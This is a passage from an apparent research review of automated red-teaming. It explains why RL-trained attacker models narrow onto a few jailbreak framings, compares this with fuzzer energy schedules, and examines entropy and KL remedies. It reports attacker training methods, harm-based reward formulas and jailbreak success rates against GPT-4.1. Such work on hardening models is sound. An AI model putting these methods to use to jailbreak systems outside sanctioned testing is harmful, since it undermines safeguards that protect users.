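Tava's second study, from November 2026, examined why a working attacker's attacks narrow. It used the same models as the first study in three new runs of 24 attacker updates each, all with the same random seed. In the co-trained run, the target trained after every second attacker update, while in the frozen run it never changed. The half-rate run was the same as the co-trained run except that the attacker's learning rate was halved.

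Tava considered six possible causes:

| Candidate | How it could narrow the attacks | Tava's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Target adaptation | The target learns to refuse known attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Delays narrowing but isn't needed for it |
| Success edge | Some attacks succeed more often than others, whatever the training | Present in all runs, source unknown |
| Reward reinforcement | Training makes successful attacks more common, and the effect compounds | Fits the records, causal link untested |
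| Row cap | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which might over-represent some kinds | Ruled out |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | Ruled out as the main cause |
| Measurement | The diversity score falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks | Length explains part of the fall |

The account derived above combines the success edge, which sets a direction, with reward reinforcement, which moves the attacker along it.

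As in the first study, Tava measured success and attack diversity retention (ADR, where 1 means no narrowing) on 26 requests kept out of training.

| Run | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Attacks that succeed, after 12 and 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50%, 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61%, 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.71 | 16%, 53% |

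The attacker narrowed sooner when the target was frozen. Its ADR fell below 0.75 at update 10, compared with update 16 in the co-trained run, though the two runs were about level by update 24. This is strong evidence that an attacker can narrow without an adapting target. If the target's adaptation were the main cause, freezing the target should have prevented or weakened the narrowing.

The evidence that target training delays narrowing is weaker. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two updates, before the target had trained, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The co-trained run was also unusually slow to narrow. The three runs of the first study, which also had co-trained targets, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The frozen run narrowed by 0.39 more than the slow co-trained run, but by only 0.27 more than the average of all four co-trained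 runs. Each round of target training lasted only about 12 optimizer steps, so a target that learned faster might have had more effect.

The half-rate run looks like a slower version of the others. After 24 updates, its success rate was close to the co-trained run's after 12, and its ADR of 0.71 was in the range of the four co-trained runs at that point. Its updates were small throughout, which is why Tava rejects large updates as the main cause. Large updates may still have given the frozen run a head start, since its first two moved it much further from the original model than the co-trained run's first two did.

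The row cap had little effect. The attacks selected for training were as varied as the full set, and in the first study's runs, their mix of strategies differed from that of all eligible attacks by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

Adjusting for attack length raised the final ADRs to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84. Length could therefore explain about half of the fall in the half-rate run, but much less of the fall in the frozen run. The adjustment is rough, as it was in the first study.

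### What the successful attacks had in common

For each of the 72 attacker updates in the first study, Tava compared the spread of the successful attacks with the spread of the pool of all valid attacks on the same requests. The successful attacks were closer together in every comparison. In the new runs, their spread was between 70% and 93% of the pool's, starting with the first update. A random selection from the pool would on average be as spread out as the pool, so success depended on what the attacks contained. However, the 72 comparisons come from only three runs, and they show what the reward selected but don't establish how the attacker responded.

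New attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled earlier successes. Tava matched each attack to its nearest neighbour among the previous pass's attacks on the same request. If that neighbour had succeeded, the new attack's success rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher. The gap was about the same in all three runs, and it didn't shrink noticeably just after the target had trained.

The attacker also wrote more attacks near its earlier successes than the number of successes alone would predict. In the co-trained run over updates 2 to 6, 13.4% of attacks had a successful nearest neighbour, compared with an expected 9.3%. Training may have pulled the attacker towards what worked. The gap could also arise because successful attacks were already clustered, and attacks in a crowded region are more likely to be another attack's nearest neighbour.

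The takeover showed most clearly in the attacks' first four words. In the co-trained run, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks over updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. The final share of the most common opening was 80% to 92% in the frozen run and 62% to 77% in the half-rate run. Attacks on different requests also became more alike, so the attacker was applying one pattern almost everywhere.

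Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time in the co-trained run and 60% in the frozen run. Attacks without it still succeeded 52% and 47% of the time, so in narrowing, the attacker had mostly abandoned attacks that worked about half the time. These rates are very close to the 60% and 50% in the worked example.

GRPO scores each attack against its group's average, which helps explain the narrowing. If 85% of attacks have the opening and succeed 62% of the time, and the rest succeed 52% of the time, the overall average is 60.5%. The mean advantage is then about +0.03 for attacks with the opening and −0.17 for the others. Tava's records for the co-trained run match this closely. From update 17, attacks with the opening had a mean advantage near zero, while the others averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 over updates 17 to 21. Once one pattern dominates, training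 suppresses the alternatives because their success rate is slightly below average, even though many of them succeed.

These attackers were still far from the best policy when training stopped. Suppose attacks with the opening count as one option and all others as another. At Tava's KL weight of 0.005, a ten-point gap in success would lead the best policy to multiply the starting odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The final odds in the co-trained run were between about 5 to 1 and 7 to 1. The narrowing therefore reflects how fast training moved and how long it ran more than where it would eventually have ended.

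### Narrowing without copying

The takeover barely changed the overlap in three-word sequences between attacks. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, the average distance between attacks on the same request started at 0.95 and stayed within 4% of that value, so the attackers weren't copying whole attacks. But a shared four-word opening accounts for only two of the dozens of three-word sequences in each attack, so this measure could hardly detect the change that was obvious from the share of attacks using each opening.

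Strategy labels can miss narrowing too. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategies became more even during training, while the average distance between attacks with the same strategy and request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. If more frequent options were crowding out the rest in that run, this was happening among versions of the same strategy, which the labels don't distinguish.

### The missing causal test

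If training amplifies whatever succeeds, a strategy that is over-represented among one pass's successes should make up a larger share of the next pass's attacks. Tava checked this and got mixed results. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, but 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the new runs. The low values don't support the explanation, but they aren't strong evidence against it, because they come from comparisons within single requests, where 16 attacks give a very noisy estimate of which strategy is doing well.

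A direct test would measure how likely the attacker is to produce each attack in a fixed set, before and after an update. This would show whether training makes successful attacks more likely, and whether it raises the probability of the common ones more than the rare ones, as the softmax rule predicts. Tava didn't record these probabilities.

The cause of the higher success rate is also unknown. It could be a weakness in the target or a bias in the one classifier that judged every attack. In Rad and colleagues' model, random judging errors slow training but don't change its end result, provided the judge accepts real successes more often than failures. This result doesn't cover a judge that consistently favours one style of attack. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge and running them against another target would help to separate these possibilities.

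Tava ran each condition only once and decided to extend the runs from 12 to 24 updates after seeing the first results. This limits comparisons of timing between the runs, but not the finding that the attacker narrowed against a frozen target. Tava also did not change the reward, which would be the most useful experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues propose corrected rewards that stop common successes from crowding out rare ones. If Tava's attacker stayed varied under one of these rewards and succeeded at the same rate, that would be much better evidence that the reward causes the narrowing.

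## Why do fuzzers favour a few paths, and do better schedules help?

Fuzzing researchers routinely change what the search favours and see whether it spreads out, the kind of experiment that is still missing for Tava's attackers. A fuzzer's power schedule is a small, separate piece of code, so they can replace it and rerun the same fuzzer on the same programs. With a new schedule, a fuzzer often reaches code sooner than with AFL's original one. Whether it finds more bugs in the end is less clear, partly because most comparisons last a day or less.

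### How AFL assigns energy

AFL first sets aside most of the seeds in its pool. For each branch covered so far, it marks one seed as favoured, preferring small seeds that run fast. It then goes through the pool in the order the seeds arrived. According to *Registered Report*, a study of AFL's design by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, AFL skips any other seed 99% of the time when favoured seeds are waiting to be fuzzed. When none are waiting, it still skips 95% of the other seeds it has fuzzed before and 75% of those it hasn't.

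Small files help because a random change to one is more likely to land somewhere useful. AFL++'s *Perf Tips* give the example of a 100-byte file in which flipping one particular bit triggers a bug. A fuzzer that flips one random bit per run has a 71% chance of triggering it within 1,000 runs. If the file were ten times as long, the chance would be about 12%.

Once AFL has picked a seed, it multiplies a base energy by several factors:

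- Speed: between 0.1 and 3, depending on how the seed's running time compares with the average.
- Coverage: between 0.25 and 3, with more energy for seeds that reach more of the program.
- Newness: extra energy for seeds that the fuzzer found recently.
- Depth: extra energy for seeds at the end of a long chain of mutations, which blind random testing would have struggled to produce.

Differences in speed and coverage alone can give one seed 360 times as much energy as another. AFL may also spend longer on a seed while its mutated inputs keep finding new coverage.

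None of these factors depends on how many inputs have already run the same path as the seed. A path here is the set of branches a run takes, with a rough count of how often it takes each one. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) studied a version of AFL that often made about 80,000 inputs from a seed in one visit, which took about a minute. That version gave a seed roughly the same energy on its tenth visit as on its first.

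### Why most mutated inputs take the same paths

Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names defined in a program file. AFL found about 280 paths. For 30% of them, only one input had taken the path. Each of the busiest 10% had between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, which were often invalid files.

This imbalance arises because a random change usually damages a valid file, such as an image, but almost never repairs a damaged one. Böhme and colleagues describe the process as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is a path, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that mutating the seed for path *i* gives an input that takes path *j*.

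Suppose an image viewer has only two paths, one for files it accepts and one for files it rejects. Böhme and colleagues suggest figures like these for an image library:

| Seed | Mutated input accepted | Mutated input rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid image | 10% | 90% |
| Invalid image | 0.001% | 99.999% |

If each mutated input replaced the one before it, the process would settle where movement in the two directions balances:

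accepted share × 0.9 = rejected share × 0.00001

The accepted share is then about 1 in 90,000. Starting from a valid image helps only briefly, because the chance that the file is still valid falls to 10% after one mutation, 1% after two and 0.1% after three.

Real fuzzers do better because they keep the valid image and can return to it. Their results then depend on how they divide their energy among the seeds. Suppose the pool holds one valid image and 99 invalid ones, each rejected for a different reason. If the fuzzer makes 1,000 inputs from every seed, about 100 of the 100,000 inputs will be valid. If it instead makes half of the 100,000 from the valid image, about 5,000 will be valid. Pools do fill up with invalid files, because an input that fails a check in a new way reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it.

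The chain also shows how much energy a seed needs. On average, getting from path *i* to path *j* takes 1/*p*ᵢⱼ inputs. Böhme and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads four characters, checks them one at a time, and crashes only on "bad!". Each mutation replaces one character at random, so the chance of getting the next character right is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. Four such steps take 4,096 inputs on average. A fuzzer that always makes 65,536 inputs from a seed before moving on uses about 262,000, or 64 times as many.

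Lower constant energy has a different drawback. In a second example, the fuzzer starts from the word "ball" and makes 512 inputs per visit, taking the seeds in turn. It finds the crash after 11 visits and 5,632 inputs. About 45% of those inputs don't begin with "b", and fewer than 5% reach "bad", one step from the crash.

The model simplifies a lot, since two inputs that take the same path can have very different chances of leading to a new one, and each new seed changes the chain. It explains why the imbalance arises but can't predict how much a particular schedule will help on a particular program.

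### How an early crash can hide later code

A crash can also keep a fuzzer on a few paths, whatever the schedule. The crash ends the run, so the code after it doesn't execute. And because crashing inputs don't join the seed pool, the fuzzer can't build on them to get deeper into the program.

Suppose an image viewer crashes on 99% of the files that pass its header check, because of a bug in the next function. Of the files that get past that bug, 1 in 10,000 trigger a second one further on. So only 1 in a million files that pass the header check trigger the second bug. Fixing the first bug would make the second a hundred times easier to find.

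Sometimes the first bug hides the second. If the viewer crashes on every image wider than 10,000 pixels, and the second bug is in later code that handles only images that wide, no input can reach it. The fuzzer's log will show many crashes and nothing new, much as in exploitation collapse, but changing the schedule won't help. The tester has to repair or bypass the first bug and run the search again.

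A schedule that rewards crashes can worsen the problem. Böhme and colleagues describe an earlier scheduler by Woo and colleagues that treated seeds as the arms of a multi-armed bandit and set each seed's energy according to whether it had already produced a crash. They argue that this biases the fuzzer towards generating more inputs that trigger errors it has already found. The scheme is similar to rewarding trained attackers only for success, which narrows the range of attacks they produce.

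### AFLFast: more energy for rarely run paths

AFLFast, the modified version of AFL that Böhme and colleagues built, sets energy with this formula:

energy = min((α/β) × 2ˢ / *f*, *M*)

Here α is the energy AFL would have assigned, and β is a constant greater than 1 that makes the first visits short. The variable *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has picked the seed, and *f* is the number of generated inputs that have taken the seed's path. *M* is an upper limit, about 160,000 in AFL.

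The factor 2ˢ deals with the fact that nobody knows *p*ᵢⱼ in advance. The fuzzer tries a seed briefly, then doubles the effort each time it returns, so it approaches the necessary energy without overshooting by much. Dividing by *f* moves energy away from busy paths. With α/β = 100, and *f* held fixed to keep the example simple, the formula gives:

| Times picked before | Energy if 10 inputs have taken the path | Energy if 10,000 inputs have taken the path |
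|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10 |
| 15 | 160,000 (the limit) | 328 |

In a real run, *f* rises with every input that takes the path, so the path loses priority as inputs accumulate, much as a source loses priority under the discovery rule of Bubeck and colleagues. AFLFast also changes the order in which it visits seeds, starting with those it has picked least often and, among those, the ones whose paths the fewest inputs have taken.

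Böhme and colleagues compared six schedules on nm over 24 hours:

| Schedule | Energy per visit, up to the limit | Crashes that AFL counts as unique |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high (AFL's own) | α | Fewest |
| Constant, low | α/β | Most at first, then overtaken |
| Linear | (α/β) × *s* / *f* | Similar to constant low by the end |
| Quadratic | (α/β) × *s*² / *f* | Strong start, then similar to linear |
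| Exponential with cut-off | None if *f* is above average, otherwise (α/β) × 2ˢ | Slightly fewer than AFLFast |
| Exponential (AFLFast) | (α/β) × 2ˢ / *f* | Most |

The two exponential schedules finished about 50% ahead of the linear, quadratic and constant low ones. With AFL's original order of visits, the exponential schedule found only a little over half as many unique crashes as with AFLFast's, so AFLFast's gain doesn't come from the energy formula alone.

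The paper's best evidence concerns 12 distinct bugs in nm, which Böhme and colleagues identified from more than 1,200 unique crashes. They ran each fuzzer eight times, for 24 hours each time, starting from an empty file. AFLFast found all 12 bugs, with average times ranging from 25 minutes to five and a half hours. AFL found eight, taking 4 to 14 times as long for each, and missed the other four in every run.

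That is a large difference, but Böhme and colleagues analysed only nm bug by bug. They fuzzed five other tools for six hours each, and three of those didn't crash under either fuzzer. Their collaborators in a hacking competition also compared the fuzzers on 150 small programs built for the contest. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average and found seven that AFL missed, though in one run AFL found four that AFLFast missed.

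Böhme and colleagues expect AFL to eventually find any bug that AFLFast finds, because their schedule leaves the mutations, and therefore every *p*ᵢⱼ, unchanged. AFLFast's advantage still matters in practice for bugs that AFL would need years to reach.

### Rare branches instead of rare paths

Loops are a problem for any schedule that counts paths, because each additional pass through a loop can create a new path, and a new path is rare by definition. *Targeted Greybox Fuzzing with Static Lookahead Analysis* (Wüstholz and Christakis, 2019) gives an example with two loops and more than 100,000 paths. A branch that avoids the loops leads to a check that fails only when one input equals 42. The path to this check soon becomes common compared with the new paths that keep appearing through the loops, so a seed that reaches the check loses energy even though it is one change away from the failure.

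They give energy to inputs that reach rarely visited places in the program, as well as to those on rare paths. They also analyse the code during the run to find where a path can no longer lead to a chosen target, and ignore differences between paths after that point. Their fuzzer triggered the failure in 27 seconds on average, while the standard fuzzer missed it in four of five attempts, each limited to 300 seconds. On 27 real programs for the Ethereum blockchain, the new method was significantly faster at reaching 83% of the difficult targets, with a median speed-up of up to 14 times. The code analysis probably accounts for much of the improvement, so these results don't isolate the effect of counting places instead of paths.

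FairFuzz, which Lemieux and Sen presented in 2018, counts how many inputs have reached each branch. A program has a fixed number of branches, so loops can't keep producing new ones. The threshold for rarity is the count for the least-reached branch, rounded up to a power of two. If 20 inputs have reached that branch, every branch reached by 32 or fewer is rare. The fuzzer then chooses seeds that reach a rare branch.

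Choosing the right seed isn't enough if most mutations of it no longer reach the branch. FairFuzz therefore tests which positions in the file it can change while still reaching the branch, and mutates only those. In the Markov chain, this changes the transition probabilities, which AFLFast leaves unchanged.

Lemieux and Sen compared FairFuzz with several versions of AFL on real programs. FairFuzz generally covered branches faster, and on programs with many nested conditions it still led by an average of 10.6% in branch coverage after 24 hours. This fits the mechanism, because keeping the outer conditions satisfied should help most on those programs. The result doesn't show how many more bugs the extra branches yielded.

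### Schedulers built on bandits

A bandit scheduler uses past results to choose which seed to fuzz next. It can avoid the problem with Woo and colleagues' scheduler by rewarding a different result. EcoFuzz, which Yue, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats each seed as an arm of the bandit and rewards it for leading to new paths. A seed gets no reward if its inputs follow only known paths, even if many of them crash the program.

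Yue and colleagues tested EcoFuzz against AFL and five related fuzzers on 14 programs, using 490 days of processor time in total. EcoFuzz found 2.14 times as many paths as AFL while generating 32% fewer inputs, and it also found 12 vulnerabilities. However, loops can inflate a path count without the fuzzer reaching any new part of the program.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *MobFuzz* that the standard bandit model does not fit fuzzing well. The model assumes a fixed set of arms with stable rewards, but a fuzzer keeps adding seeds, and the rewards change during the run. A seed that has just led to ten new paths may have no undiscovered paths left nearby.

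MobFuzz uses a bandit to choose among combinations of goals, such as running fast, using a lot of memory, or matching more of the bytes that the program compares. The score for each combination is

score = average past reward + γ × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of choices so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen this combination, and γ sets how much to explore. After 100 choices, a combination tried 4 times gets a bonus of about 1.07γ, while one tried 64 times gets 0.27γ. The bonus brings neglected combinations back into use even if their early results were poor.

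A separate rule divides energy among the seeds. While there are untried seeds, each gets a small, equal amount. After that, seeds that do better on the chosen goals get more.

Zhang and colleagues tested MobFuzz on 12 real programs and a standard collection of known bugs. It covered at most 6% more code than the other fuzzers but found three times as many unique bugs. Its extra goals may explain why the gain in bugs was so much larger than the gain in coverage. A bug that exhausts memory can lie in code that every fuzzer has already covered, but a search guided only by new branches is not directed to keep testing that code.

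### Entropic: information per seed

Entropic, by Böhme, Manès and Cha (*Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, 2020), favours seeds whose mutated inputs behave in varied ways. It measures variety with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *q*ⱼ log₂ *q*ⱼ

where *q*ⱼ is the share of the seed's mutated inputs that show behaviour *j*. If 99% of a seed's mutated inputs end in the same rejection and 1% do something else, *H* is about 0.08 bits. If they spread evenly over eight behaviours, *H* is 3 bits. With energy in proportion to entropy, the second seed gets about 37 times as much.

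AFLFast scores a seed by how often inputs have followed that seed's own path, whereas Entropic scores it by which behaviours its mutated inputs trigger. Under Entropic, a seed on a rare path can still score badly if nearly all its mutated inputs fail the same check. Over a long run, the most common behaviours would dominate every seed's score, so Entropic counts only behaviours that are rare across the whole search.

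Böhme, Manès and Cha added this schedule to LibFuzzer, another widely used fuzzer, and tested it on more than 250 open-source programs. It was substantially more efficient than LibFuzzer's previous schedule. LibFuzzer's developers invited them to add it to the main version, and it later ran on more than 25,000 machines. No other schedule described here was tested so broadly, and adoption at that scale suggests that the gain holds outside the laboratory. The main result is again how quickly the fuzzer discovers new behaviour, not how many bugs it finds.

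### Do the gains hold up?

AFLFast's lead shrank soon after its release. In August 2016, AFL's creator, Zalewski, announced a revised AFL that borrowed from AFLFast, in *"FidgetyAFL" implemented in 2.31b*. He had noticed that AFLFast spent very little time on each seed before moving on, so it got through the whole pool quickly. The revision cut the time per seed by a factor of 20 and didn't count how often inputs took each path, which makes it essentially the constant low schedule from the comparison on nm.

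Zalewski tested the original AFL, the revised AFL and AFLFast on four programs, measuring how much of the coverage map each one filled. On the image library libjpeg-turbo, AFLFast's lead over the original fell from 15% after one hour to 5% after six, and the revised AFL's lead fell from 13% to 4%. On libpng, the revised AFL was about 10% ahead after an hour but slightly behind after six, and AFLFast never led. On the file-patching tool patch, both newer fuzzers did much better than the original and about as well as each other. Each program had only two or three runs, so small differences mean little.

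These results suggest that much of AFLFast's early advantage came from shorter visits, and that counting paths added less. Böhme acknowledged in September 2016 that the revised AFL had an edge over the first AFLFast, but said that a new version of AFLFast found bugs sooner. The AFLFast team later ran both ten times for 24 hours on two security-critical programs, libxml2 and OpenSSL. AFLFast needed 9 hours on libxml2 and 19.5 hours on OpenSSL to find as many paths as the revised AFL found in 24. Counting paths therefore seems to speed up the search, but by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7, far less than in the original comparison.

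The AFL++ documentation still lists schedules derived from these two as its most effective. The default, "explore", is the constant low schedule, and the alternative, "fast", is the exponential one.

A larger test asked whether AFL's own energy rule does any good. It was part of the work that Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022) published as *Dissecting american fuzzy lop*, which examined AFL's design choices one at a time. The results are in FuzzBench's *score report* (FuzzBench is a service that runs fuzzers on a shared set of programs). The test covered 25 programs, with runs of 23 hours, and compared AFL's rule with four replacements:

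| Energy rule | Distinct bugs found | Average code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AFL's own | 277 | 94.9% |
| Random energy | 271 | 95.4% |
| AFL's own, without extra energy for new seeds | 266 | 94.9% |
| Constant high energy | 266 | 94.7% |
| Constant low energy | 244 | 93.5% |

Coverage here is the median run's coverage as a share of the most that any run reached on that program, averaged over programs.

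Random energy did about as well as AFL's formula, covering slightly more code and finding slightly fewer bugs. However, the bug totals pool all runs, and the number of runs varied. On the first seven programs in alphabetical order, random energy had 95 runs, AFL's formula had 104 and constant low energy had 120. Random energy's bug total may therefore be a little too low. Constant low energy came last despite having the most runs.

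Constant low energy performed poorly, but this may not contradict Zalewski's improvement. AFL had made shorter visits since 2016, so this test probably lowered energy that was already low. Shortening visits seems to help only up to a point.

FuzzBench labels the report preliminary. The test didn't include AFLFast, FairFuzz or Entropic, so it provides no direct evidence about schedules that use rarity or information. It does show that a plausible set of rules about speed, coverage and depth can stay in a popular tool for years while contributing very little.

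### From coverage to bugs

In the same results, coverage and bug counts can be only loosely related on a single program. On the network analyser Wireshark, constant low energy covered the least code of the five rules but found the most bugs, ten. On one of the two tests of the PHP interpreter, AFL's rule and random energy had coverage within two percentage points of each other, but AFL's rule found one bug and random energy nine.

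In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) compared code coverage with bugs found across 10 fuzzers and 24 programs. The two were very strongly correlated, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage often gave a different winner from ranking them by bugs. Large differences in coverage matter because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never reaches. But when the coverage of two schedules differs by only a few per cent, as it often does, it is a poor guide to which will find more bugs.

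The evidence also doesn't cover long runs. The tests of AFLFast, FairFuzz and AFL's energy rule all stopped within 24 hours, whereas OSS-Fuzz tests programs continuously. Each further bug tends to take longer to find as a search goes on, so a schedule that saves time on difficult bugs could matter more later. But the gain could also fade, as it did on libjpeg-turbo. Böhme and colleagues also started from an empty file. A long-running project usually has a large pool of saved inputs, and its fuzzer is already past the early period when new schedules make their fastest gains.

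Large projects also run many copies of a fuzzer at once, which can distort the counts that a schedule relies on. According to its project notes, AFLFast seems to perform poorly when several copies share seeds, because a copy that imports a seed has the wrong estimate of how common that seed's path is. A path that the other copies have run a million times can therefore be treated as rare.

### When rare paths are a waste of effort

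A path can be rare because it leads to interesting code, or because it is an unusual way for an input to fail. An image viewer might have hundreds of error messages, some of which almost no input triggers. A schedule that only counts how many inputs take each path will give the paths to those messages the same priority as paths through a rarely used decoder.

*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in software that handles network protocols. A web server, for example, moves through a sequence of states as it receives a header and a body and then sends a reply. Changing almost any byte in a valid exchange can send the server into error handling. The paper's fuzzer, SGFuzz, records the sequences of states that occur during testing and assigns energy in two steps.

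The first step rewards rarity. If half of the states along a seed's sequence have had fewer visits than average, the seed gets 50% more energy. The second step multiplies the result by

number of mutated inputs / number that followed the same sequence as the seed

A valid exchange is easy to break, so few of its mutated versions follow the same sequence, and its factor is large. If 10 out of 200 do, the factor is 20. When an input already ends in an error, its mutated versions often end in the same error, so its factor stays close to 1. SGFuzz limits the total energy to ten times the original. The factor is an imperfect signal, because an invalid input whose mutated versions end in many different errors would also get a large one.

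On eight protocol programs, SGFuzz covered an average of 34 times as many sequences of states as LibFuzzer in 23 hours. It reached the same branch coverage more than twice as fast, exposed known bugs that depend on the program's state about twice as fast, and found 12 new bugs. SGFuzz changes the energy, but also which inputs the fuzzer keeps and which bytes it mutates, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the schedule. Covering 34 times as many sequences only about doubled the speed of finding known bugs, so most of the additional sequences evidently didn't lead to a new bug.

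AFLSmart, introduced in *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (Pham, Böhme and colleagues, 2018), handles invalid inputs more directly. It uses a description of each file format to measure how much of a file is valid, and gives more energy to files that are more valid. It can also add, delete and swap whole sections of a file. In 24-hour tests on large, well-tested programs, AFLSmart found 33 bugs, while AFL and AFLFast found 16. The drawback is that someone has to write the descriptions. One member of the team spent five days on ten formats, which were enough for all 16 programs in the study.

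A fuzzer that favours valid files can miss bugs in error-handling code, which an adversary can reach by sending malformed files. An input that reaches an untested error handler might reveal a bug, but one that is rejected in the same way as many earlier inputs is unlikely to reveal anything new.

A bug that AFLSmart found in WavPack, an audio compression library, also shows the limit of what any schedule can do. The bug appeared only when a sound file had a second, valid format section with particular settings. AFL and AFLFast change bits, bytes and blocks without tracking where sections begin and end, so they are extremely unlikely to assemble one in the right place. The probability of that step in the Markov chain is close to zero, so the energy needed, which is one divided by that probability, is very large. AFLSmart found the bug because it could insert a complete section in a single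 mutation.

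## Do entropy bonuses and KL penalties keep attacks varied?

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties can help keep an attacker's wording varied, but neither is designed to keep its strategies varied. In the most direct test, an attacker trained with both still settled on a narrow set of framings. Both are extra terms in the training loss, so researchers can easily add or remove them.

### What each term does

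With both terms included, training minimizes

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − *c* × H(π)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses this form to train a model that writes errors meant to fool a checker. Subtracting H(π), the Shannon entropy of the policy, rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many outputs. The KL penalty discourages the attacker's output distribution from moving far from that of its reference model.

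The two terms overlap. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, split the KL penalty into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The last part is the cross-entropy, which is large when the attacker writes text that the reference model would rarely write. A KL penalty therefore combines an entropy bonus with a penalty on such text.

Suppose two attacks always succeed, and the reference model writes one of them 100 times as often as the other. For equally successful outputs, the policy that minimizes the whole loss has

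odds = (odds in the reference model)^(β/(β + *c*))

The odds stay at 100 to 1 with only the KL penalty, become even with only the entropy bonus, and are 10 to 1 when the two have equal weights.

Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus suits a search for failures. The KL penalty preserves the reference model's bias toward certain texts, which has nothing to do with whether they succeed as attacks. The entropy bonus treats all texts alike, so if two strategies work equally well and one has 1,000 times as many wordings, it gets 1,000 times the probability. Most possible texts are also gibberish, so a strong bonus can make the attacker incoherent.

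Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps in practice. Perez and colleagues' attacker became much more repetitive when they weakened the penalty. Yin and colleagues argue that it is too weak to stop entropy from collapsing, and they replace it with an entropy bonus. For reasoning models, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also leaves the penalty out because it often makes little difference or does harm, though the paper cites work in which the penalty preserved entropy.

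### How entropy can hide a collapse

If the text of an attack determines its strategy, the total entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(text) = H(strategy) + H(wording within a strategy)

The last term is an average over the strategies. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, derive the same split for correct solutions to maths problems. Three imaginary attackers, each choosing evenly among its options, show what the total can hide:

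| Attacker | Strategy entropy | Wording entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 strategies, 1,024 wordings each | 3 bits | 10 bits | 13 bits |
| 1 strategy, 8,192 wordings | 0 bits | 13 bits | 13 bits |
| 8 strategies, 64 wordings each | 3 bits | 6 bits | 9 bits |

The attacker with one strategy has the same total entropy as the first attacker with eight, and the attacker with the lowest total still uses all eight.

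Strategy makes up an even smaller part of the total entropy in real attacks. Training software usually reports the average entropy per token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step) in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. A 100-token attack with an average of 1 nat per token has about 144 bits of entropy in total. Going from eight equally likely strategies to one removes 3 bits, which lowers the average by only 0.02 nats per token if the wording stays as varied as before.

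An entropy bonus also gives the same reward for a bit of entropy whether it comes from wording or strategy. Changing a few words rarely makes an attack fail, while changing its strategy often might, so rewording is usually the less risky way to earn the bonus.

Yu and colleagues measured both token entropy and the variety of strategies in maths training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, and calculated the effective number of strategies in each model's correct solutions. This number is e raised to the strategy entropy in nats, so eight equally common strategies count as eight. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the two models kept 84% and 86% of their effective number of strategies. These were the lowest figures at each size, so low token entropy may still have been a warning sign, but the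 loss of strategies was much smaller than the drop in token entropy suggested.

In the same experiments, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones. If attackers behave similarly, some of the entropy a bonus preserves will be in attacks that fail. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size.

### An attacker and a target trained together

The main evidence on attackers comes from a June 2026 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues. An attacker first learns to write single-message attacks against a fixed target. It can then move on to conversations, where it sees each reply before writing the next message, or to co-training with a target that also learns. In co-training, the attacker and target take turns training for ten steps each. Half of the target's training requests are harmless, and it earns reward for answering them helpfully, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

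GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, judges the replies on three scales from 0 to 10:

attack reward = relevance × (harm + detail) / 200

A reply that ignores the request scores zero, however harmful it is. A second reward, with half the weight, measures whether the attack stays faithful to the request, follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions and reads coherently. Training scales each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that a reward that varies little still affects the total.

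Against GPT-4.1, the success rate of single-message attacks by a 14-billion-parameter attacker rose from 23% to 79% on a held-out set of harmful requests. For conversational attacks, it rose from 59% to 90%. The conversational attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller models it had never trained on.

Co-training made the target safer, but unevenly. The attack success rate fell from 19% to 5% on a standard set of harmful requests, but was still 24%, down from 39%, on a collection of jailbreaks from outside the training. The researchers tentatively attribute this remaining weakness to the attacker's loss of variety.

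That narrowing happened despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, 20 times the weight in Tava's runs. The penalty may even have helped preserve the dominant framing. Bullwinkel and colleagues print a failed attack in which the untrained attacker already uses this framing. If that example is typical, staying close to the reference model meant continuing to use the framing.

The attacker's instructions may also have contributed, because the second reward favoured attacks that followed them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several different sets of instructions, but did not try this.

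### Two remedies at the level of words

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to keep token entropy up. The first was an adaptive entropy bonus adapted from Yin and colleagues. Its weight depends on the current average reward *r*:

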